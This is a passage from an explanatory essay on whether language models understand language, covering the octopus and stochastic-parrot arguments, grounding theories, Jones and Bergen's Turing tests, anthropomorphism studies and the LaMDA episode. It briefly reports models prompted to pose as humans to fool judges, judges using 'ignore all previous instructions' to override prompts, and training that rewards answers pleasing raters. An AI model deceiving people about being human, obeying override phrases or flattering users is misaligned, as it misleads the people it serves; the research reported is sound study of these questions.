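Bender and Koller also predicted that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive behavioural test. They gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and in one of its five continuations the advice was to strap the sticks to the chest and run away. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They thought the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. The prediction was wrong. GPT-3, released the same year, could reliably add two-digit numbers after a few examples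 in the prompt, and today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller expressly held that the amount of text made no difference, so they could not explain this by saying that chatbots are trained on survival guides while O had heard only two people's chatter.

The failed prediction doesn't affect their definition. They discussed programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in each language, with no matched examples. If these became as good as ordinary translation programs, they wrote, it would follow, perhaps surprisingly, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That position is consistent, but it means that good translation could never count against their view, because they would conclude that the task doesn't require understanding.

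Bender and Koller's argument is narrower than many people who repeat it suppose. They used "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict text. They allowed that other kinds of training data might teach some aspects of meaning, and most chatbots have had further training on people's judgments. They also considered a model that learns from all the Java programs on GitHub, without ever seeing one run, and then has to work out a program's output. Colleagues pointed out that the programs include unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could in principle use these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise them, but regarded them as partial grounding. Ordinary prose contains something similar when a writer describes a situation and reports what happened next.

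*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a mathematical result that assertions in text allow a learner to emulate meaning in some languages, roughly those in which each expression keeps the same value wherever it appears. In arithmetic, "3 + 5" is always 8, and a learner that sees enough true equations can treat "3 + 5" and "8" as interchangeable. English doesn't meet this condition, because "she" or "the bank" can refer to different things in different sentences. The result concerns what a learner can guarantee in all cases, so it doesn't rule out learning English well enough for most purposes.

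Bender and Koller also drew on research with children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learn words better when an adult names something they are both looking at. This is good evidence about toddlers, but weaker evidence about a program trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

### What the "stochastic parrots" paper claimed

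The best-known phrase in the debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. People now often use the phrase for the cruder idea that a model repeats sentences it has memorised, but the paper's definition also allows the model to produce new sentences.

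The paper also raised concerns that don't depend on its claims about meaning, including concerns about money, energy and whose writing ends up in the data. One widely used collection excluded any web page containing a word from a list of about 400, mostly sexual terms, and so probably removed many harmless pages by and for gay and transgender people. Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as developers could afford to document. They also worried that fluent text could mislead readers when nobody was accountable for it. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them" in Hebrew.

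The paper gives two reasons to think that language models do not understand text. The first is the Eliza effect, which explains how a model's text could seem meaningful without being so. The effect can't show that the text is meaningless, because readers also imagine a writer's intentions when they read letters from friends, which do have meaning. The second is that a model's output cannot rest on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This argument draws a conclusion about what is inside the model from evidence about its training data. The paper also cites experiments in which models of the time lost their high scores once researchers removed accidental clues from the tests. Those results count against the models tested, but we cannot assume they hold for every later model.

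### "It only predicts the next word"

A language model's training task does not rule out understanding, although many people think it does, because the task does not determine how the model performs it. For example, a model might have to continue the text "4,817,220,936 + 2,051,774,385 =". There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so no training collection could contain more than a tiny fraction of the answers. A model that reliably predicts what follows the equals sign must have some procedure for adding. It is still only predicting the next token, but it does so by adding, as a student does to write the next digit in an arithmetic exam.

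Grammar provides a less artificial case. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) uses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". To prefer "are" to "is", a predictor has to connect the verb with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. A program that counts sequences of up to four words can't do this, and one that counts longer sequences fails if a writer puts enough words between the noun and the verb. GPT-2 handled most sentences of this type correctly.

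In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky used nonsense sentences to argue against statistical accounts of grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, but presumably neither had ever appeared in English, so a statistical model would have to treat them alike. This was a fair criticism of programs that counted word sequences. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to 25 commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) complain that critics still apply it to today's models, a mistake they call the "String Statistics Strawman". They point out that people learn language from sounds, yet nobody infers that people can represent only sounds.

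Their examples also show why a model's raw probabilities are hard to interpret. GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because the second sentence has rarer words. A low probability can reflect bad grammar, unusual vocabulary or an odd idea, and a nonsense question may well be improbable for more than one of these reasons.

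Still, good prediction may not require a grasp of the world. Training rewards a model for its average success over trillions of tokens, and shallow cues are enough to predict a large share of them, such as "time" after "once upon a". A model could do well on average and still get the occasional word wrong when it depends on knowing what socks are for. Researchers therefore have to investigate how much a particular model represents of the world.

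### Meaning as a network of concepts

Several philosophers and scientists have tried to show how text could be enough for some understanding. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny that meaning depends on reference in the way the octopus story assumes. People understand "justice" without an object to point at, and they can think about an aphid-sized accordion though none exists. Most people could also recognise a new kind of postage stamp, such as one made of glass or a chip inside the envelope, because it would still be something one pays for to get a letter delivered. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in how its concept relates to others, as "stamp" does to "payment", "letter" and "delivery".

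The case for language models then runs as follows:

- The meaning of a concept depends mainly on its relations to other concepts.
- Human writing carries information about these relations, because human concepts helped to produce it.
- A system that predicts text can learn them and come to have internal states that are related in similar ways.
- So a system trained on text can acquire important parts of meaning.

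Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced the movements. They grant that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some words but not others. They also accept that models trained on text differ from people in many ways, such as having no experience of acting on their surroundings.

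Critics object that relations among symbols, however rich, never connect those symbols to anything outside them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that models have systematic internal relations but denies that these amount to the kind of meaning found in human thought. The words "left" and "right" illustrate the problem. A reader on a distant planet could learn from text alone that most people write with the right hand and that the heart is usually a little to the left. The reader could answer hundreds of questions about the two words and still not know which side is which.

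What is missing matters less for some purposes than for others. The distant reader couldn't direct a taxi, but could follow an argument about left-handed scissors. "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" is closer to the argument, because a reader can tell what is wrong with it from how socks, food and meditation relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill have a good answer to the octopus argument if understanding means correct use, but they mostly leave it unanswered if understanding means reference, though they give reasons for not defining understanding that way.

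### Reference through other people

One can also accept that meaning needs reference but deny that reference needs personal contact with things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with ants whose trails happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have asserted nothing. When Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence, he asserts something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. Luke still refers to Peano, even though all he knows about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence he read, which fits Gödel better.

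In an example Mandelkern and Linzen take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, Luke can refer to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. In another, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean elms by "elm". Kripke and Putnam held that reference depends largely on a word's history and on deference to experts. The words in a language model's training text have that history too. If the model belongs to the community in the relevant way, "Peano" in its output refers to Peano.

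It is difficult to establish whether a model belongs to the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen note that models use words much as other members do, but they offer no decisive argument. They also set aside whether the model itself, rather than its words, refers to Peano. This limits what their account can show about understanding, since "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia also refers to Peano, though the encyclopedia understands nothing. If they are right, a model's words can refer even though it lacks sight and touch, but it remains open whether the model has understood the user's words.

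Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a language model's words even refer to anything. They argue that words mean something on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false, because what she meant by "bat" determines what she said. If a model prints the same sentence with no intention behind it, nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about.

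Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a good case that intentions matter for people, but a weaker one that models have nothing comparable. Suppose a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window, and then that it is flapping its wings. Suppose researchers also found that when the model wrote "bat", it had an internal state that already separated the animal from the equipment, and that this state led to "flapping". The state would then play part of the role that Sita's intention plays. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that models have intentions of roughly this kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that an intention requires more, such as beliefs about an audience. They do accept that people can learn true things from a model's outputs, even though they call those outputs meaningless.

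### Grounding through training

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look to training for the missing connection between a language model and the world. They call this the vector grounding problem because language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of the explicit symbols in older programs. They distinguish several things that people call grounding, which *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists as referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They argue that the dispute is about referential grounding, a connection between a model's internal states and things in the world, and that this connection does not require a body.

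Their proposal uses a general theory of representation. A fuel gauge carries information about the petrol level and was installed for that purpose, whereas tree rings carry information about a tree's age without existing to do so. An internal state of a model would represent a fact if it carried information about that fact and training had kept it for that reason. Ordinary text-prediction training rewards a model for matching further text. When people rate a chatbot's answers for truth, however, they apply a standard from outside the text. Training may then keep a state that tracks which city is the capital of Australia because it leads to correct answers about Australia.

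This account fits chatbots better than the octopus argument does because it covers the later training that Bender and Koller excluded. It works particularly well for code, where an automatic checker can run the program and supply the inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller's Java learner lacked. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) contrasts Mollo and Millière's position with the octopus argument and argues that intelligence needs grounding, whether or not text can supply it.

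But raters don't always check the facts. They may prefer an answer because it is polite, confident or agreeable, and training will then preserve states that track what pleases raters. InstructGPT's obliging reply about socks could be an example. So the account applies to at most some of a chatbot's internal states, and it applies much less to a base model. It also assumes that a history of selection can produce reference, which Searle would have rejected.

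### Which premises evidence could change

According to van Duijn and colleagues, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick holds that the question is ultimately empirical, and that researchers should settle it by studying models' representations rather than relying on thought experiments alone. Experiments on models can test some premises of the philosophical arguments, but not those that depend on how one defines meaning or understanding.

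| Argument | What evidence could help to settle | What depends on a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Which properties of brains produce understanding | Whether a system can understand when the person running it does not |
| Block | Whether a given model retrieves its replies or works them out | Whether sensible behaviour is all there is to intelligence |
| Bender and Koller | Whether systems trained on text fail at tasks about the world | Whether meaning must connect language with something outside it |
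| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Whether a model's states select one reading of an ambiguous word | Whether such states count as intentions |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Whether a model's states are related as human concepts are | Whether those relations are enough for meaning |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Whether models use words as other speakers do | What makes something a member of a language community |
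| Mollo and Millière | Whether training keeps states because they track facts | Whether that history is enough for reference |

People can agree on the results of every experiment and still disagree about whether language models understand, because they define understanding differently. A supporter of the octopus argument and a supporter of conceptual roles might both accept that a chatbot spots most category errors, does so by combining information about the words, and has never touched the objects those words refer to.

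### Other ways to frame the question

Some writers have concluded that "Does it understand?" is a poor question. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the debate in 2023, when researchers in the field were about evenly divided. They suggested that there may be several modes of understanding, each suited to different problems, and that language models might have one that differs from ours. This would explain how a system could write well about physics and then fail at something a child can do. But people could use "a different kind of understanding" to excuse any failure unless they specify what that kind is good for. Naming a purpose, as Weizenbaum demanded, would help here too.

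Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are best seen as cultural and social technologies, which let people use information that others have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents in the making. Writing, print and markets are earlier examples. Gopnik has also compared language models to libraries. People ask who chose a library's books, who can get at them and what happens to those who rely on them, rather than whether the library understands them.

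This is a sensible way to think about a chatbot's effects on society, but it is less useful for explaining a particular reply. No book in a library discusses eating socks after meditating, yet a chatbot will compose an answer to a question about it. Calling the model a technology doesn't explain what in the model determines whether that answer is a warning or a set of vague theories. A pocket calculator is a technology too, and we can still ask whether it adds correctly or only stores the answers to a few sums.

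Two books from 2025 take opposite sides in the debate. In *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna prefer to call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", and they are at least as concerned with who profits from talk of intelligence. In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and reason that answering a question involves knowing things, which involves believing them. They also rightly object to dismissing a system as "just" a next-word predictor. But someone who thinks a chatbot only appears to answer questions will not accept their starting point, and Block's machine illustrates how such appearances can mislead.

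Futrell and Mahowald take a position between these, though not halfway. They think it has become hard to maintain that the leading models don't understand language at all, even if the models understand it differently from people. Commentators disagreed about how moderate this position was. Millière called it a compelling middle path, while Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz thought the centrism was an illusion. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues wrote that language models are useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas human language depends on a mental system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald replied that this conclusion doesn't follow even if each part of the description is true, since a probabilistic system can also build hierarchical structures.

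Elliot Murphy and colleagues, another group of commentators, cited a test built on an invented word. In the test, "glart" refers both to a group of alien creatures and to the action of pleasing, and the question is whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. They gave the question to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which produced the intended answer and added that the answer might change if "glart" arranged its subject and object differently from the English verb "please". Futrell and Mahowald don't generally approve of judging a model by a single prompt, and they note that a model may use a different process to explain grammar than to write ordinary sentences.

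## How people judge whether a chatbot understands

Most people form their opinion of a chatbot by talking to it. Researchers have studied these opinions in two main ways. In some studies, judges try to tell a chatbot from a person. In others, people who know they are dealing with a chatbot say which mental abilities they think it has. Weizenbaum suggested collecting figures like these but never published any. The results reflect the judges at least as much as the chatbots, since people can all agree that a chatbot understands them and be wrong.

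### Jones and Bergen's Turing tests

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began with a public online game, which they reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Players took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games when it had its best prompt, and correctly identified real people in only 66%.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, then ran a controlled version with 500 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some acted as human witnesses. Each of the others questioned one witness for up to five minutes, without knowing whether it was a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, and then judged whether it was human.

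A suspicious judge who questions one witness at a time could call any witness a machine. Turing's original game prevents this because the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time and has to choose between them. Jones and Bergen (2025) used this arrangement in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. Most participants took four turns as judge and four as witness. The judge chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the human and gave a reason. The programs waited about 0.3 seconds for each character of a reply, plus some time for reading, so that their speed would not give them away. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a 15-minute test with 205 people.

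The models received one of two prompts. The shorter one told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and added background such as recent news. The longer persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges took each witness for the human.

| Witness | One witness, 5 minutes (2024) | Two witnesses, 5 minutes (2025) | Two witnesses, 15 minutes (2026) |
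|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | – | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | – | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4, persona | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, persona | 50% | – | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | – | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | – | 36% | – |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | – | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| Real people | 67% | – | – |

A judge who guessed between two witnesses would be right half the time, and judges who compared GPT-4.5 with a real person did worse than that. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask about life on campus, but even they picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games. Tripling the time limit didn't help judges much. GPT-5's 59% was only just above chance after statistical correction, but the judges couldn't reliably pick out the human.

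### What ELIZA's score says about the judges

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to check that judges were paying attention, and most of them were. Judges took ELIZA for the human in 23% of games, which also puts an upper limit on careless judging. If judges had either recognised ELIZA or tossed a coin in every game, they would have tossed a coin in 46% of games.

The real proportion was probably lower, because many judges who chose ELIZA gave reasons that don't suggest they thought it understood them. One wrote "they were sarcastic" and another "I don't think AI would be so rude". They expected an AI to be polite and helpful, not to answer questions with more questions. ELIZA's score is therefore a poor measure of the Eliza effect. It includes judges who found ELIZA rude, and it would miss someone like Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that ELIZA was a program.

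### Why passing does not measure understanding

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's parameters. Whatever GPT-4.5 understood of a judge's questions, it presumably understood about as well with either prompt. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which would be a very strange result if the score tracked understanding, since GPT-4o could write working computer code and summarise a legal contract.

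Most judges weren't looking for understanding. In the five-minute tests with two witnesses, they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To explain their verdicts, they most often cited style, such as a typing mistake, and the flow of the conversation. A witness's ignorance was among the most reliable signs that it was human, so a model that showed everything it knew would have lost. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

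Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style cannot be the whole explanation, since a winning model has to look more human than the real person on the other half of the screen. This is not very convincing if judges go by slang and spelling, because a model can use more slang and casual spelling than a real person does. They acknowledge that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. But they are right that slang alone would not have been enough. A model also has to stay on the subject and answer what the judge asks, which ELIZA could rarely do. So a pass is some evidence that a model uses language correctly in small talk, but little evidence that it can do anything harder.

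Judges who typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, were among the most accurate. So were those who tried to override the model's prompt with commands like "ignore all previous instructions". This suggests that ordinary conversation is an easy test for a chatbot to pass. It doesn't show that nonsense exposes a chatbot, because few judges tried either approach and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

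### Was Turing's test about fooling people?

Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Weizenbaum's version of the test, not Turing's own, is open to the criticism that it was a bad idea from the start because it rewards deception. In 1966, Weizenbaum described ELIZA as a "striking form of Turing's test", although he had written its script by hand to get the most effect from the least machinery. From the early 1990s, the annual Loebner Prize contest rewarded programs in the same tradition. PC Therapist won the first three contests, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky publicly urged the founder to revoke his "stupid prize".

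Gonçalves argues that Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to do what people regarded as intelligent. Turing was content to use chess to test this until two critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, dismissed chess because it follows rules and insisted on language as a harder challenge. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said that it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it produced a structure planned in advance. Gonçalves infers that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass.

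The history is persuasive, but Gonçalves portrays Turing as stricter about tricks than he was. In Turing's 1950 paper, an imaginary witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and then answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to confuse the judge.

Gonçalves's rule also weakens his own claim that language models now pass. Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt because it had worked best on earlier players, which looks like engineering a system to pass. They reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without a prompt would fail by admitting that it was an AI. The short prompt comes closer to following Gonçalves's rule, but the models given it lost to real people in more than 60% of games.

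### What makes a chatbot seem to have a mind

Most users know they are talking to a program. In a 2024 paper, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming reported a survey of 300 American adults, about 67% of whom saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to see it as conscious. Familiarity may cause the belief, but people who sense a mind in ChatGPT may also enjoy using it more, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

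The 67% figure includes everyone who chose 2 or more on a scale from 1, for "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, for clearly having them. The title of Live Science's report on the survey, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, overstates this result, since people who chose a number just above 1 thought consciousness possible but very unlikely. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the question to 410 more Americans in the summer of 2024. This time 57% chose a number above 1, but the median was 6, so at least half the sample thought consciousness very unlikely or ruled it out.

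The same participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for abilities such as knowing and reasoning, and 12 for feelings such as fear and happiness. They also guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing advice that was presented as ChatGPT's but came from earlier participants. When the advice differed from their answer, they switched 58% of the time. The advice was right only 62% of the time, so switching barely improved their accuracy. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more of its advice, but those who rated it as more conscious did not. Overrating what a chatbot knows may do more practical harm than imagining it has feelings, at least for questions of fact.

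Designers can make a chatbot seem more human without making it seem cleverer. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,400 people in six countries, all of whom knew they were talking to an AI. One change gave the chatbot a human name and picture, an informal tone and a varying response speed. Another made it express empathy and ask friendly follow-up questions. On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, the first change raised ratings by about 0.20, the second by 0.18, and both together by 0.39. Ratings of its intelligence, competence and consciousness didn't change significantly. The combined effect was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

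An experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) varied an AI adviser's name, picture and writing style. A human writing style mattered more than a photograph or the name David, but the eight designs together accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike people found the adviser. The rest must have come from elsewhere, including differences among the people.

What a chatbot writes about itself may matter more when people judge whether it is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot seemed more conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion than when it displayed knowledge. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such a reflection. This is awkward for developers, who have good reasons to want a chatbot to admit uncertainty. People also disagreed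 about what the cues meant, and the same cue could raise one person's rating and lower another's.

### Does knowing how the program works remove the effect?

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of computing to one of four groups. One group watched a video of under five minutes on how a language model generates text. Another watched a video presenting language models as tools, a third watched one presenting them as companions, and the last watched no video. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

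The explanation did not lower the ratings. The companion video raised the average to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups combined. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, since they averaged 1.62 outside the companion group. Ratings of cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering averaged 4.47, so they had room to fall but didn't. It isn't obvious that they should have fallen, because knowing what task a model was trained on doesn't settle whether it reasons.

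In a second experiment with 604 people nine months later, the companion video again raised the ratings. People who had watched the video about the mechanism were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. They apparently became more careful without changing their minds about what the program was.

In the 2023 Turing test game, players who knew more about language models were better at detecting them, but the later controlled tests found no reliable advantage from such knowledge. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review of research on artificial agents, which found that people ascribe beliefs and intentions to systems even while acknowledging that the systems have none. Some of this may just be a manner of speaking, since a driver can say that the satnav wants her to turn left without believing that it has desires.

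Gonçalves quotes a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Someone who has read ELIZA's rule for "I am BLAH" can predict the program's reply to such a sentence before typing it. Neither a short account of next-token prediction nor a computer science degree lets anyone predict a language model's replies that way. This could be why people quickly see less intelligence in ELIZA once it is explained, while explanations seem to have little effect on their view of chatbots.

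### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. His job included checking whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language, so he had far more experience with such systems than most users. That June he published an edited transcript of several conversations he and a colleague had with it. Google placed him on leave and dismissed him the following month.

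Lemoine's questions cast LaMDA as a sentient speaker. Early in the transcript, he said he assumed that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA agreed and added that it wanted everyone to understand that it was a person. A program that continues a dialogue plausibly would be likely to produce this answer, because the question already describes the speaker as sentient. When Lemoine asked what gave it pleasure, LaMDA mentioned spending time with friends and family. This was false, since LaMDA had no friends or family, but it was a plausible continuation of the interview because a human interviewee might well say it.

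Other people got different replies. When Nitasha Tiku, a reporter for *The Washington Post*, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself an AI-powered dialog agent. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had assumed she wanted a robot. If he was right, LaMDA's descriptions of itself depended on what the questioner seemed to want, and his transcript was no better as evidence than hers. The writer Janelle Shane made the same point by interviewing GPT-3 as if it were a squirrel, and it replied that being a squirrel was exciting.

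The transcript would probably have looked much the same whether or not LaMDA was sentient, but this does not rule out that it was. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* treats the episode as part of a wider habit among scholars and journalists of describing language models in human terms.

Lemoine's training did not keep him from this belief, but he hadn't relied on it much. He told the *Post* that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then looked for ways to demonstrate it. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who made such claims. But some prominent researchers were open to related ideas. A few months earlier, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Lemoine's case shows that an insider can come to this belief, but we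 can't tell from it how many do.

### Mistaking people for machines

Judges also make the opposite error of mistaking a person for a computer. Researchers call this the confederate effect, after the human "confederates" in Turing tests. At the first Loebner Prize contest in 1991, three judges decided that Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, was a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human could know so much about the subject.

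In the 2024 test, judges took a third of the real people for machines. One judge was 100% confident that a witness was a machine because the witness replied slowly and wouldn't say where they grew up, though plenty of people wouldn't tell a stranger that. People also make this error when they only read a conversation, as they do when someone posts a chatbot's answers online. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who read transcripts from an earlier Turing test judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the human witnesses.

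Judges may have become more suspicious as chatbots improved, because good writing no longer shows that the writer is a person. Even so, people are not good at spotting chatbots. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a chatbot. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when it was a chatbot.

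### The AI effect

People can also refuse to give a machine credit for what they have seen it do. The AI effect is the tendency to think that a task requires intelligence only until a machine succeeds at it. Gonçalves calls it the counterpart of the Eliza effect, and thinks Turing chose ordinary people as judges partly because he expected experts to explain away a machine's intelligence. Jefferson and Polanyi's dismissal of chess is an early example, although they made their objection before any machine could play well.

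People are sometimes right to lower their opinion of a program after learning how it works. Anyone who thought ELIZA understood them had good reason to change their mind on seeing its rules, and the same would be true of Block's machine. But it is a mistake to conclude that a task never required understanding only because a machine has done it. A critic who now says this about Bender and Koller's bear problem may be right, but needs a reason that would have seemed just as good before chatbots could solve it.

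### What researchers and the public believe

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on computers and language, and 480 people responded. About half (51%) agreed that some generative model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand natural language in a non-trivial sense. When the statement allowed models that also learn from other data, such as images, 67% agreed. Both statements were about what some model could do in principle, so a researcher could agree with them and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. Writers often wrongly cite the survey as a vote on whether language models already understand.

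Noemi Dreksler and colleagues later asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by given dates. The median answer for the end of 2024 was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. For 2034, the medians were 25% and 30%.

The table compares the wording and results of the main surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
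|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 480 language researchers, 2022 | Could some model trained only on text understand language in a non-trivial sense? | 51% agreed |
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 Americans, 2023 | How conscious is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | 67% chose more than 1 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 Americans, 2024 | The same | 57% chose more than 1; median 6 |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 1,100 people in ten countries | Did the chatbot seem conscious, on a five-point scale? | 75% chose 4 or 5 |
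| Dreksler and colleagues | 582 AI researchers and 838 Americans, 2024 | What is the chance that an AI with subjective experience will exist by the end of 2024? | Medians of 1% and 5% |

The figures for the public range from a median of 5% to a majority of 75%, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked their question just after a four-minute chat with GPT-4o, when people could easily take "conscious" to mean something like alert or responsive. They also asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned whether the chatbot had understood their point of view, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Evidently, many people will rate a chatbot's consciousness when asked, although the idea hadn't occurred to them during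 the conversation.

The public surveys in the table asked about consciousness, so they are weak evidence of whether people think a chatbot understands a prompt. The ratings of knowing and reasoning are more relevant, and they were far higher. Someone who gives ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for feelings has not confused it with a person, but may still misjudge its intelligence.

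## Nonsense questions put to GPT-3

Between 2020 and 2022, several people tested whether GPT-3 understood questions by asking it absurd ones. They expected a program that understood such a question to notice that it made no sense. GPT-3 usually gave a straight answer instead, and people disagreed about whether the model or the test was at fault.

### Eyes on a blade of grass

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access to GPT-3, described his conversations with it in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). GPT-3 only continued text, so he began with five ordinary factual questions and their correct answers, a prompt that OpenAI suggested for this purpose. He then added his own questions and let the model answer them.

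GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. It also answered that Lacker's foot has two eyes, and that the sun and a blade of grass have one each. When Lacker asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, GPT-3 answered two. It answered "How do you sporgle a morgle?" with "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." Lacker finally asked whether it understood these questions, and it answered that it did.

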